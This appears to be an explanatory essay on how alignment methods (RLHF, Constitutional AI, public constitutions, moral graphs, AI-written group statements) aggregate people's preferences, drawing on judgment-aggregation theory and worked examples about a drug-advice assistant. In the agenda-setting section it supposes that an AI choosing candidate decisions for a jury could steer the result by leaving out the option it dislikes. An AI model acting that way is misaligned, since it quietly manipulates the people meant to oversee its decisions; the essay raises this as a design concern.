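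The argument for investing also assumes that the better judge of one event is no more likely to be the better judge of the other. Under that assumption, the figure of 25% is reasonable. But if one trustee is right about both events and the other is wrong about both, the chance of success is 9% whichever of them is right, and they should decline. Before a group overrides its members in this way, it should have some reason to think that their errors on different questions are unrelated.

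The drug assistant's case is closer to the trustees', because its users bear the harm. Its principals' unanimous wish to answer or refuse therefore has less authority than A and B's wish for a bridge that affects only them. Many systems will fall between the two. A company's managers, for example, have a financial interest in their chatbot and a responsibility to its users. Nehring does not settle such mixed cases.

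### One fact and one value

The accuracy results assume that every reason is true or false. "Harm is likely" fits this assumption, but "harm weighs heavily" fits it only if there is a correct weight.

There is still a good argument for voting on beliefs and preferences separately. Suppose harm is unlikely, and each person in a large group has a 60% chance of knowing this. Two thirds of the group give harm a low weight, whatever they believe about its likelihood. Only 40% of the group both know that harm is unlikely and give it a low weight, and only they want the AI to answer, so conclusion-based voting leads to a refusal. Premise-based voting leads to an answer, because 60% say harm is unlikely and two thirds give it a low weight. The majority would want this result if everyone knew the truth, since two thirds would then want an answer. This argument doesn't require that a correct weight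 exist.

The case for voting on reasons is much weaker when all the reasons are values. Suppose 30% of a group would refuse a medical request because they give heavy weight to harm, and a different 30% would refuse because they think an assistant should never take a doctor's place. Refusing has 60% support, but each reason would lose a vote 70% to 30%. Nobody has made a factual mistake, so accuracy is no reason to override the majority, which would lose only because its members have different reasons for wanting the same thing.

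This suggests that the group should first settle the facts by whatever method is most accurate, then vote on the decision with those facts stated. If Ana, Ben and Cal settle on a 5% chance of harm, the assistant answers, because Ana and Ben want an answer at that probability and only Cal doesn't. Once everyone uses the same probability, the median expected harm is that probability multiplied by the median weight, so a vote on the weight and a vote on the decision can't conflict. If several values are at stake, voting on the decision lets each person take all of their own values into account.

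In the first stage, members should give a probability rather than a yes or no. Whether 5% counts as "likely" depends partly on how bad the harm would be, so at that same estimate Cal might sincerely say yes and Ana no, and their values would again affect the factual vote. Cal could still exaggerate his probability to get a refusal, and Ben would have to vote as though the chance were 5% when he believes it is 20%. The developer can reduce exaggeration by rewarding accurate estimates, if somebody eventually learns what happened. Ben's problem is harder to avoid, because the group can't act on two different probabilities at once.

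### An AI that has to explain itself

If the principals voted only on the decision, the group has no reason to give a user who asks why the assistant refused. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) notes that this conclusion-based procedure always leaves the group's judgments incomplete, which may be acceptable in law but not as a general solution. The assistant could answer that harm is likely or that harm weighs heavily, but either answer would attribute to the group a claim that two of the three principals reject. It could truthfully report that two principals wanted a refusal for different reasons, provided somebody had recorded those reasons.

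The missing reasons also matter in practice. An assistant with only the result of the vote cannot know that a study of the drug's risks could change Ben's mind and end the majority for refusing. Bovens and Rabinowicz similarly argue that citizens in a democracy can contest a decision more easily when the reasons for it are public. An assistant that knows its principals' majority view on the weight of harm can also apply it to a drug they have never discussed.

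Some groups may prefer to keep their reasons private. Dietrich and List describe conclusion-based voting as the minimal liberal approach, which lets people who disagree deeply accept a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. Conclusion-based voting suits a family choosing a film with its assistant better than it suits a hospital system that turns down requests for treatment.

Premise-based voting gives an explanation, but not always a convincing one. The drug assistant would say that it answered because harm is neither likely nor especially serious, even though two of its three principals thought it should have refused. If those two voted strategically, it would refuse and give two reasons that most of the principals don't believe. The result may also depend on how someone divided the decision into reasons.

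A developer can guard against some of this by collecting votes on both the reasons and the decision. When the two agree, the assistant can act and give the majority's reasons. When they conflict, it can show the principals both results and ask again before acting, as it could with the bridge.

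## What do current alignment methods combine?

A group can vote on reasons only if someone asks its members for them. In RLHF, annotators report only which response they prefer, so it works like a conclusion-based vote. Newer methods collect principles, reasons or values. None of the methods in this table separately collects people's estimates of how likely the relevant outcomes are.

| Method | What people tell the developer | How the answers become one result |
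|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Which of two responses is better | A reward model ranks responses, roughly by Borda count |
| RLHF with majority labels | Which of two responses is better | A reward model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win |
| Public constitution | Which rules an AI should follow | Organisers keep the widely supported rules, and an AI model applies them |
| Constitution built from reasons | Why they preferred a response, and what they want from AI | An AI model groups and summarises the answers as principles |
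| Public review of a company's rules | How they rank several responses, and why | Researchers or an AI model propose changes, and staff decide |
| Moral graph | What matters in a situation, and which of two values is wiser | The values that people judge wiser guide the AI |
| AI-written group statement | Their opinion on a question | An AI model drafts statements, and a voting rule picks one |

### RLHF as a Borda count

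In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to their favourite, one to the next and none to the last. An option's total is the number of times it wins when each voter compares it with each of the others. For AI responses, the Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative.

Suppose five annotators compare a full answer about the drug, a guarded reply that leaves out the schedule for cutting the dose, and a refusal. Three rank the full answer first and the refusal last, as Ana does. The other two rank the guarded reply first and the full answer last, as Ben does. The table shows how many of the five prefer each row's response to each column's.

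| | Over the full answer | Over the guarded reply | Over refusal | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Guarded reply | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The guarded reply has the highest Borda score, although a majority prefers the full answer to it.

Halpern and colleagues set out a theorem that a reward model of the Bradley–Terry kind ranks responses in exactly this order. It assumes that the developer has unlimited comparisons and that the model can give each response any score. When the model fits the data as well as it can, every response satisfies

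Borda(y) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

Here r is the score, and z runs over all the candidate responses, including y itself, which counts as a tie. The left side is how often people prefer y, and the right side is how often the model predicts they will. If the prediction were too low, raising r(y) would improve the fit. The right side depends on y only through r(y) and increases with it, so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher r.

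In the example, the best-fitting model scores the guarded reply about 0.31 above the full answer and 1.55 above refusal. It predicts that 58% of annotators prefer the guarded reply to the full answer, but only 40% do. The prediction is wrong because one score per response can't reproduce all three percentages, and the guarded reply's unanimous win over refusal raises its score.

The last stage of training can magnify such a gap. Under ideal conditions, it multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(βr), where β is higher when the developer penalises drift less. If all three responses start out equally likely and β is 1, the assistant gives the guarded reply 51% of the time and the full answer 38%. If β is 5, it gives them 82% and 18% of the time.

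Ana and Ben disagree only about how likely harm is. All five annotators would presumably want the full answer if a study put the chance at 5%, and the guarded reply if it put the chance at 20%. The guarded reply may be a sensible hedge while the chance of harm is unknown. But the reward model doesn't rank it higher because of that uncertainty, and would rank it the same way if the two groups disagreed about values instead.

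According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those with strong but narrower support. Critics object that this can reward blandness. Whether that is a fault depends on whether people disagree about values or facts. A compromise can be fair to people with different values, but if one side's estimate is correct, a compromise is still wrong, though less so than the mistaken estimate.

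### Majority labels and other rules

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems take a majority vote on each comparison before training the reward model, and discard the size of the majority as noise. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many of these votes they win. In the example, the full answer wins two votes, the guarded reply one and refusal none. The full answer now ranks first, so the developer has changed the assistant's preferred response through a step that may have looked like data cleaning.

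Condorcet's jury theorem gives some justification for using the majority label when annotators disagree about a fact. But if five annotators split three to two over values, using the majority label leaves two of them with no influence on that comparison. The developer can't tell from the comparisons which kind of disagreement it is.

Annotators who know the rule can also exploit it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* discusses research showing that people may gain from misreporting their preferences when a reward model works like a Borda count. Suppose the three annotators who want the full answer falsely rank refusal above the guarded reply. The guarded reply's score falls from 70% to 40%, refusal's rises to 50%, and the full answer wins with 60%. Under the Copeland rule, the full answer would have won with their honest rankings.

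The same review describes loss functions (formulas that measure a model's errors in training) that approximate the Copeland rule without first turning the labels into majority votes. Another loss function approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that conflicts with the fewest pairwise judgments. Developers can therefore choose a voting rule, but all of these rules combine preferences that people have already formed.

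Some newer methods keep more of the disagreement between annotators. One gives each response a range of scores, and another learns different scores for different groups of people. Both could show that annotators disagree about the full answer, but neither would show that a study could settle the disagreement. If a developer used the separate scores to give each group its own assistant, Ben's group would get one that withheld the dosing schedule even if Ben's estimate of the harm was wrong.

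### From preferences to principles

Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, replaces many human comparisons with a written set of principles, called a constitution. A language model criticises and revises its own responses using these principles. A grader model then picks which of two responses better fits a principle, and developers train on these choices.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* likens collecting principles from people to moving from preference aggregation to judgment aggregation. A developer then has to consider whether the principles are consistent and cover every case. The review adds that choosing a constitution is itself a social choice, because somebody has to decide whose principles to include and how to break ties between them.

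The comparison fits only partly. In the discursive dilemma, the judges shared a law that determined what followed from their findings. A constitution often has no such rule. Suppose one principle is to give useful medical information and another is to avoid advice likely to cause serious harm. Both apply to the drug question, and neither takes priority. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody must still use discretion to resolve such conflicts.

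Ana, Ben and Cal could all vote for both principles. Whoever applies the principles must then decide whether the chance of harm is 5% or 20%, and whether that counts as "likely". In Constitutional AI the grader model does this, so the principals supply some of the values and the model supplies the factual beliefs. This is a kind of separation between values and beliefs, but it is hidden because the grader outputs only its choice of response, not the probability it assumed.

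### One constitution, several decisions

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much the way principles are combined matters. They used Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads people's choices between pairs of chatbot responses and proposes principles that might explain those choices. A model then marks which response each principle favours in each pair, or that the principle doesn't apply.

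Clifford and colleagues selected up to 30 principles for each constitution and applied them to new comparisons in five ways. In the first, a language model read the constitution and chose. The second took a majority vote across the principles. The third ranked the principles by their accuracy in training and used the highest-ranked one that applied. The fourth used a decision tree that checked one principle at a time, and the fifth combined many small trees.

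They also tested a refined set of principles, after dropping weak ones and rewriting vague ones. The table gives averages over three datasets and six models. Accuracy is how often a method chose the response the person had preferred, and guessing would score 50%.

| How the principles combine | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, refined | Agreement with AI judge, original | Agreement with AI judge, refined |
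|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Priority order | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |
| Many trees combined | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |

With the refined principles, the AI judge and the majority vote were almost equally accurate, but they chose different responses in more than a fifth of comparisons. When they differed, the judge matched the person's choice only about 52% of the time, so a developer can't use accuracy to choose between them.

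The trees did worse partly because decision trees are an inefficient way to represent vote counts. A tree needs at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 endpoints to reproduce a majority vote of 29 principles exactly, but only 59 to reproduce a priority order of 29 principles. A tree small enough for people to read therefore tends to behave like a priority order. With the refined principles, the trees and the priority order agreed 95.5% of the time.

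Models also interpreted the same words differently. When two models both thought a principle applied, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. When a single model was asked twice, its answers matched about 81% of the time, so some of the disagreement between models comes from inconsistency within each model.

Clifford and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate a constitution together with whatever applies it. They suggest that an AI judge may fill gaps in the principles with its own background preferences. This seems likely, and the judge may fill gaps in the facts in the same way. But the principles in this study came from a model's guesses about other people's choices, and a carefully written constitution might leave less room for interpretation.

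### Building a constitution from people's reasons

One choice can have many explanations, so guessing the principle behind it is risky. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asks the user to rephrase this in English. A longer one names the two unfamiliar words and asks for context. An annotator preferred the longer response. A model given only this choice might infer a principle about detail, but the annotator had written that the shorter response seemed snarky and dismissive.

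Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses such written reasons. A language model turns each reason into one or more general principles. Software groups similar principles, and the model summarises the most central ones in each group. The method scores each summary by how well it predicts annotators' choices. It also draws principles from a survey in which people described the values AI should follow. These go through similar steps, but the final score measures how closely the statements in a group resemble each other, as a rough sign of consensus. The finished constitution has five principles from each source.

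The researchers compared the new constitution with one that Inverse Constitutional AI produced from the annotators' choices, without their reasons. Of 51 survey participants, 41 preferred the new constitution for themselves, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Forty-three thought it was more morally grounded, and two thought the other one was.

This doesn't establish that the reasons made the difference, because the new constitution also drew on the survey of values and the baseline didn't. Fairness came up in 11.5% of the survey answers and 0.7% of the annotators' reasons, and safety came up in 10.7% of the answers and 2.5% of the reasons. All 70 comments that cited safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new constitution. The survey could therefore explain much of the new constitution's success. A fairer test of the reasons would have added the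 same survey principles to the baseline.

When another 50 people rated principles one at a time, the advantage disappeared. The baseline's principles had slightly higher average ratings on all nine questions, although only one of the differences was statistically significant. Bell and colleagues take this as a sign that people judge a constitution as a whole. Ten good principles about style can still seem inadequate if they leave out safety, and rating each principle separately would not reveal that gap.

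The researchers also trained a small language model on each constitution and gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. They found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the responses from the model trained on the new constitution and 37% of those from the other. The two models did about equally well on a test of general knowledge.

The method collects reasons, which could contain factual beliefs, but its first step probably removes those beliefs. If Ben wrote that the drug advice would hurt many users, the language model might turn this into "avoid advice that is likely to hurt many users". Ana would accept that principle too, because it leaves out Ben's claim about this drug, which is what they disagree about.

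Bell and colleagues regard their constitutions as candidates for people to discuss and ratify. The people whose reasons were used never saw the resulting principles.

### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public choose the principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how about 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people submit short statements and vote on them. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person.

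The organisers sought a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography, but they admitted only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, drawing partly on Anthropic's existing constitution. The company thinks these made little difference to the result, given how many statements the public added, but the organisers didn't test this by running a version with different opening statements.

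The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that it considered hateful, irrelevant, duplicate, technically infeasible, or about product features rather than values. This left 275 statements. Polis had sorted participants into two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept statements that enough people in both groups supported. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for a grader model.

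Requiring support in both groups protects the smaller one from being outvoted, but it leaves some hard questions open. Some people wanted the AI to put the common good before individual rights, and others wanted the reverse. Neither statement had enough support in both groups, so neither entered the constitution. A model still has to make that trade-off when a case requires it, but without instructions from the public.

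Merging similar statements also reduced the influence of rules that many people had proposed, since keeping every version would have given those rules more weight in training. The organisers didn't want an idea to gain weight just because people hadn't seen that others had already proposed it. They weren't sure this was the right decision.

Anthropic trained one small model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions overlapped by roughly half, and the public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. People found the two models about equally helpful and harmless. The models did equally well in maths and reflected similar political views.

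These small differences don't show that the public and the company wanted nearly the same thing. Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts, and it acknowledges that some public principles may not have been relevant to those prompts. It also had to reduce the weight of the harmlessness data by hand, because early versions apologised for harmful behavior when a user only said "hey". Choices like this can affect a model at least as much as the wording of a principle does.

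*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the academic paper on the project, starts from a growing consensus that developers shouldn't be the only ones to decide how language models behave. The project shows that the public can take part in writing the rules, but its votes mixed beliefs with values. One rejected statement was "AI should not give advice". One participant might support it because they think AI advice is often wrong, and another because they think advising people is a job for humans. Polis would record the same vote from both, even though more reliable AI would change only the first participant's mind.

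### OpenAI asks people to rank responses

OpenAI took a different approach with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported a larger process that followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people. This process also had about 1,000 participants, who lived in 19 countries and could all read English. About a third of the participants lived in the United States.

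Participants ranked responses to prompts instead of voting on the rules. OpenAI chose prompts on subjects where the ideal behavior is debatable and generated four responses to each, three of which were meant to cover a range of realistic opinions. Each participant ranked the responses to between five and 20 prompts and explained the rankings. Participants also scored OpenAI's criteria for judging the responses and added their own.

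To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model use the document to rank the same responses. People agreed with this ranker about 80% of the time. OpenAI warns that the document can be read in several ways, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its reading. The 80% therefore measures agreement with one model's interpretation. Clifford and colleagues found the same dependence on the interpreter for other constitutions.

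The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The last group shows why a ranking is hard to interpret, since someone may rank a critical response low because its tone is rude or because they believe the conspiracy theory. Participants' written explanations could help distinguish these cases, but OpenAI used them to look for support for proposed rules, not to separate beliefs from values.

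OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants' judgments. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked these against participants' explanations. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The direct result was a revised document, which OpenAI then had to apply to its models. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

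The reviewers considered questions that the participants hadn't, such as whether a permissive rule could enable manipulation on a mass scale. That question is largely factual, so it makes sense to consult people who know how the system works. But some participants may already have ranked responses low for fear of manipulation. If a reviewer then rejects a more permissive rule for the same reason, the process counts the danger twice. OpenAI could have avoided this by asking participants to ignore the risk when ranking responses, or by telling them beforehand what it believed about the risk.

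### What the companies have done since

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in. In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The company wants its models to use judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. A model that minimises harm has to estimate how likely harm is, so more of the factual beliefs behind its decisions will be its own.

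Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) sets out the company's own vision for its model's values and behavior. It explains the reasons for its guidance, which may help a model resolve conflicts that a bare list of principles leaves open. Anthropic has also consulted far more people than it did in 2023. According to its *Public Benefit Report* (2026), it asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many said they wanted more time for life outside work. Such answers can help a company decide what to build, but the survey is further from collective decision-making than the 2023 vote, because people's hopes don't determine which of two conflicting rules should take priority.

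### Asking about values directly

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that both rankings and written principles are poor records of what people value. They object that preferences mix values with impulses, social pressure and addiction, so a person who keeps scrolling through a feed may appear to value it. They also object that a written principle can be a slogan that sounds like a value but gives little guidance. They propose "thick" models of value, which would represent why people care about something and how their values support each other.

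A moral graph is one attempt to collect such values. A chatbot asks people what they would pay attention to in a situation, such as advising someone on a difficult choice. Other participants then judge whether one of the resulting values is wiser than another in that situation. The graph records these judgments as links, and a developer can train an AI to follow the values that participants judge wiser.

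This separates values from impulses and slogans, but not from factual beliefs. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who values honesty because it enables trust. Whether honesty enables trust is partly an empirical question, and a participant who thinks honesty often destroys trust may judge a different value to be wiser. The link in the graph wouldn't show whether the two participants disagreed about how much trust matters or about how honesty affects it.

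### Letting an AI write the group's opinion

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine combines opinions written in ordinary language. Participants write what they think about a question, and a language model drafts several statements for the whole group. Another model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Participants then criticise the winning draft, and the system writes new drafts.

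People can express factual beliefs in their opinions, so this method takes in more than RLHF does. But the system doesn't check those beliefs or separate them from values, and it may lose some opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested a simpler task, in which language models summarise many people's opinions without a vote. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and 4,500 human evaluations of summaries. They compared 18 models and found that the summaries tended to under-represent minority views. The size of this bias is uncertain, because the comparison relied on an automated judge whose ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48).

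A vote on the drafts gives participants some protection against a poor summary, but it favours statements that avoid contested reasons. Ben and Cal would both approve of a statement that the assistant shouldn't explain how to come off the drug. Cal would object if the draft added that harm is likely, and Ben would object if it added that even rare harm is unacceptable. The draft without reasons would probably win, and it would hide their disagreement about the reasons as much as a vote on the conclusion does.

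## How can the choice of questions change the group's answer?

Whoever writes the questions a group votes on can often change the group's answer without changing anyone's mind. The set of propositions or options put to a group is called its agenda. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) gives the example of a central bank whose board decides by majority vote what to believe about the economy.

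| Proposition | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise | Yes | No | No | No |
| GDP will grow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| If GDP grows, prices will rise | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, perhaps because the bank would then raise interest rates. The board would reject that conclusion by two to one in a direct vote, so the chair has it vote only on the other two questions. A majority answers yes to each, and together those answers imply that prices will rise.

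These votes have the same pattern as the discursive dilemma, but the judges in that case could see that their findings clashed. This board sees only two results, and they are consistent with each other.

### Which rules would stop the chair?

Dietrich defines three kinds of protection, assuming that members' own opinions don't change with the agenda:

- Basic agenda-insensitivity: if a proposition is on two possible agendas, the group reaches the same judgment on it under both.
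- Full agenda-insensitivity: this also holds for propositions that the group settles only by implication, like the rise in prices on the chair's agenda.
- Focal agenda-insensitivity: this holds for stated and implied propositions, but only those that every member accepts.

Majority voting on each proposition gives basic protection as long as the results are consistent, because the vote on growth doesn't depend on what else is on the agenda. It doesn't give full protection, and the chair exploits this. But full protection is of little use. If an agenda has more than one question, the only rules that provide it either copy one person's views or give the same answer whatever anybody thinks.

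A group might settle for basic and focal protection together. If it also adopts its members' judgments whenever they agree on everything, its rule must then satisfy two axioms:

- Independence: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition.
- Implicit consensus preservation: if every member's judgments imply some claim built from the propositions on the agenda, the group's judgments must imply it too.

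Majority voting breaks the second axiom in the earlier damages case, where every claim passed although all three judges would have denied damages. Dietrich shows that the axiom is equivalent to requiring the group's complete set of judgments to match some member's. If the set matched nobody's, every member would reject that exact combination, and the group would overrule them all.

Dietrich proves that for almost all agendas, only a dictatorship satisfies both axioms. One exception is an agenda with at most two questions, where majority voting works if the group has an odd number of members. Any two majorities share at least one member, and that member agrees with the group on both questions. With three questions, majority voting can fail, as it does in the damages case.

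The other exception is a nested agenda, in which each proposition implies the next. "The chance of harm is at most 5%" implies "at most 10%", which implies "at most 20%". Each member's judgments on such a list depend only on where they start saying yes. With an odd number of members, the majority starts saying yes where the median member does, so the group's judgments always match that member's.

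This is an argument for asking people about a single numerical quantity, but the choice of questions can matter even then. Suppose three people put the chance of harm at 3%, 7% and 15%. A majority rejects "at most 5%" and a majority accepts "at most 10%", so the group puts the chance between 5% and 10%. But if they are asked directly whether it is in that range, two of the three say no.

### The order of the questions

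A chair who can't change the questions may still be able to choose their order. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List, 2002) describes a government that votes on four proposals. All its members agree that it can't increase all three kinds of spending without raising taxes.

| | More for education | More for health | More for defence | Raise taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
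| Minister 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minister 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Minister 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The government sticks to its earlier decisions. If it votes on taxes first, it rules out an increase, approves more money for education and health, and then has to reject more money for defence. If it votes on taxes last, it approves all three spending increases and then has to raise taxes, which every minister opposes. Someone who cares mainly about defence would therefore put taxes last.

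List proves that the order in which a group considers propositions can reverse a decision exactly when the group's views on the separate propositions contradict each other. No rule can always prevent this if it treats members equally, decides every question and allows any consistent opinions. The group could avoid the problem by accepting only claims that a very large majority supports. For the government's four proposals and the claim that links them, a threshold above 80% would prevent opposite results. But three ministers would then have to agree unanimously, so they would rule out a tax rise and decide nothing about spending.

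The order of questions can also change a single person's conclusion. List imagines someone inclined to accept that young people should be free to plan their lives after school and that, if so, compulsory national service is unjustified. The same person is inclined to accept that national service reduces crime and that, if so, it is justified. This person will end up opposing national service if they consider freedom first, but supporting it if they consider crime first. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses this model to explain why people's choices change with the way a problem is presented. An annotator who reads about the patients the drug advice would help before reading about those it would hurt may be affected in the same way.

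### Different questions about the same decision

A group's chair can sometimes change the result just by rewording the questions. Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, adapt an example from 1991, when German politicians debated moving the parliament and the government from Bonn to Berlin. They imagine a committee of three in which one member wants to move both institutions, another only the parliament, and the third only the government. The committee could vote on any of three pairs of questions.

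| Questions | Majority answers | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Should the parliament move? Should the government move? | Yes, yes | Both move |
| Should the parliament move? Should both be in the same city? | Yes, no | Only the parliament moves |
| Should the government move? Should both be in the same city? | Yes, no | Only the government moves |

Each pair of questions settles where both institutions will go, so nobody can complain that the chair left something out, but each pair gives a different member exactly what that member wanted. In *Judgment aggregation*, Dietrich (2006) calls choosing between such pairs logical agenda manipulation and points out that a chair who isn't allowed to avoid a topic can still do it.

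Cariani and colleagues look for rules that give the same result under every equivalent wording, which stops people from manipulating the result by rewording the questions. If there are enough questions (ten for a group of 1,000), such a rule must always adopt some member's complete set of opinions. It can't treat all members equally, and unless it is a dictatorship, members can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly.

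They think the group can avoid this problem if it is allowed to leave matters undecided. It can then adopt the most common complete set of opinions and make no decision if several are tied. This is fair, but the Bonn committee would decide nothing. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so even in a large group the most common set might have very few supporters.

In two experiments, the psychologist Bonnefon found that describing the judgments positively or negatively could reverse people's preference between voting procedures. These reversals led to large swings in the collective judgment they endorsed.

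### Who sets the agenda for an AI?

Developers often choose which responses an AI's principals compare. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have the circular preferences described earlier over the full answer, the guarded reply and refusal. If a developer shows them only two of these responses, any of the three can win, depending on which pair the developer chooses.

Increasingly, an AI makes this choice. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a system in which an AI proposes several candidate decisions and a jury's votes determine which one it carries out. The AI no longer controls the outcome directly, which the paper presents as a safety benefit. But an AI that can predict the jury's votes could still have a lot of control over the outcome by leaving out the option it dislikes. The system's operators can also change the candidates, the jury and the voting rule.

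In one set-up in *Habermolt* (2026), a language model is told in a single request to write 15 candidate statements, each taking a different approach, and AI agents representing people then rank them. The researchers want to know whether the model's bias still matters once the agents do the ranking. Ranking can correct a bias towards bad statements if the list also includes good ones, but the agents can't rank a position that the model left out.

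Principles raise the same problem. Suppose a grader model takes a majority vote across three principles. "Be informative" and "respect people's choices" favour answering the drug question, while "avoid harm" favours refusing, so the assistant answers. A developer then splits "avoid harm" into avoiding physical injury, protecting vulnerable users and not replacing doctors. If all three favour refusing, the assistant now refuses by three votes to two, even though the developer may only have wanted to make the principle clearer. In the public constitution project, organisers did the opposite by merging similar statements.

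The choice of training prompts also sets an agenda. If every drug question in the training data comes from a healthy adult, annotators will mostly approve of full answers, and the reward model may then score full answers highly even for users with a history of seizures. Annotators who would have objected can't do so, because nobody asks them about such users.

### How near-duplicates change the rewards

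Developers can change the result of RLHF without leaving any response out, because a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda score, which depends on the alternatives in the data.

The previous section described five annotators who compared three responses. Suppose the language model that writes the candidates produces four versions of either the guarded reply or the refusal, and annotators are evenly split between versions of the same response.

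| | Borda score with one version of each | With four guarded replies | With four refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Guarded reply | 70% | 58% | 88% |
| Refusal | 20% | 8% | 38% |

When there are four guarded replies, the full answer ranks first, even though no annotator has changed their mind. The guarded reply had been ahead because every annotator preferred it to refusal. That preference now counts for less because most of the guarded reply's comparisons are with copies of itself. Including four refusals instead has the opposite effect.

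This can easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues explain that language models tend to produce many variants of a few basic answers, so the number of variants depends as much on how the developer sampled and filtered responses as on what people prefer.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that the standard method is not robust to approximate clones. A method is robust in this sense if a new response that is close enough to an existing one gets almost the same score and barely changes any other score. They also tested the problem using a language model, which wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model trained on the original data gave romance the highest average score, but art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

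Their repair gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. They represent each response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. The weight w of a response is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response. Training then minimises

−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x preferred to y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

Here r is the score, P is the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The last term, weighted by λ, stops the scores from growing without limit.

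In their illustration, the space is a square with responses at three corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response very close to the third gives those two a combined weight of 0.42 and leaves the other two with 0.34 and 0.24, so the added response takes its weight mostly from its neighbour. In the drug example, if the four guarded replies share the weight of one, the guarded reply leads again. In the Paris test, the weighted method gave each topic about the same score with and without the duplicates.

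Procaccia and colleagues designed the Paris test to show the problem, and they say it doesn't indicate how common the problem is in practice. Their proofs also assume many comparisons of each pair of responses, but in real data a response may appear in only one comparison.

The bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a duplicate. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on how the developer measures similarity. The method assumes that people value similar responses similarly. But "reduce the dose over two weeks" and "reduce the dose over twelve weeks" are almost the same text, and one may be dangerous. If the measure doesn't reflect the difference in timing, the method will treat these two conflicting pieces of medical advice as one.

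No voting rule can completely solve the problem, either. Some rules ignore exact copies, but *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) proves that a rule can't always ignore imperfect ones if it follows the majority when there are two candidates. Suppose 101 people rank two similar guarded replies, G1 and G2, and a refusal:

- 50 people rank G1 first, then G2, then refusal.
- 50 people rank refusal first, then G1, then G2.
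- One person ranks G1 first, then refusal, then G2.

Without G2, G1 beats refusal by 51 votes to 50. Without G1, refusal beats G2 by 51 to 50. So if a guarded reply wins when all three are present, removing G1 makes refusal win, and if refusal wins when all three are present, removing G2 makes G1 win. This is consistent with the result of Procaccia and colleagues. Their method keeps the scores almost the same, but a tiny change is enough to reverse the order of two nearly tied responses.

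### Letting the AI choose the voting rule

A developer can also leave the choice of rule to the AI, often without meaning to. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) tested three language models on cases where two users want different things. Du gave each model both users' ratings of five options and asked it to recommend one, then compared the models' choices with two rules. The first rule picks the option with the highest total rating, and the second picks the option whose lower rating is highest. In one case, the users rated option C at 1 and 9, and both rated option D at 4, so the first rule picks C and the second picks D.

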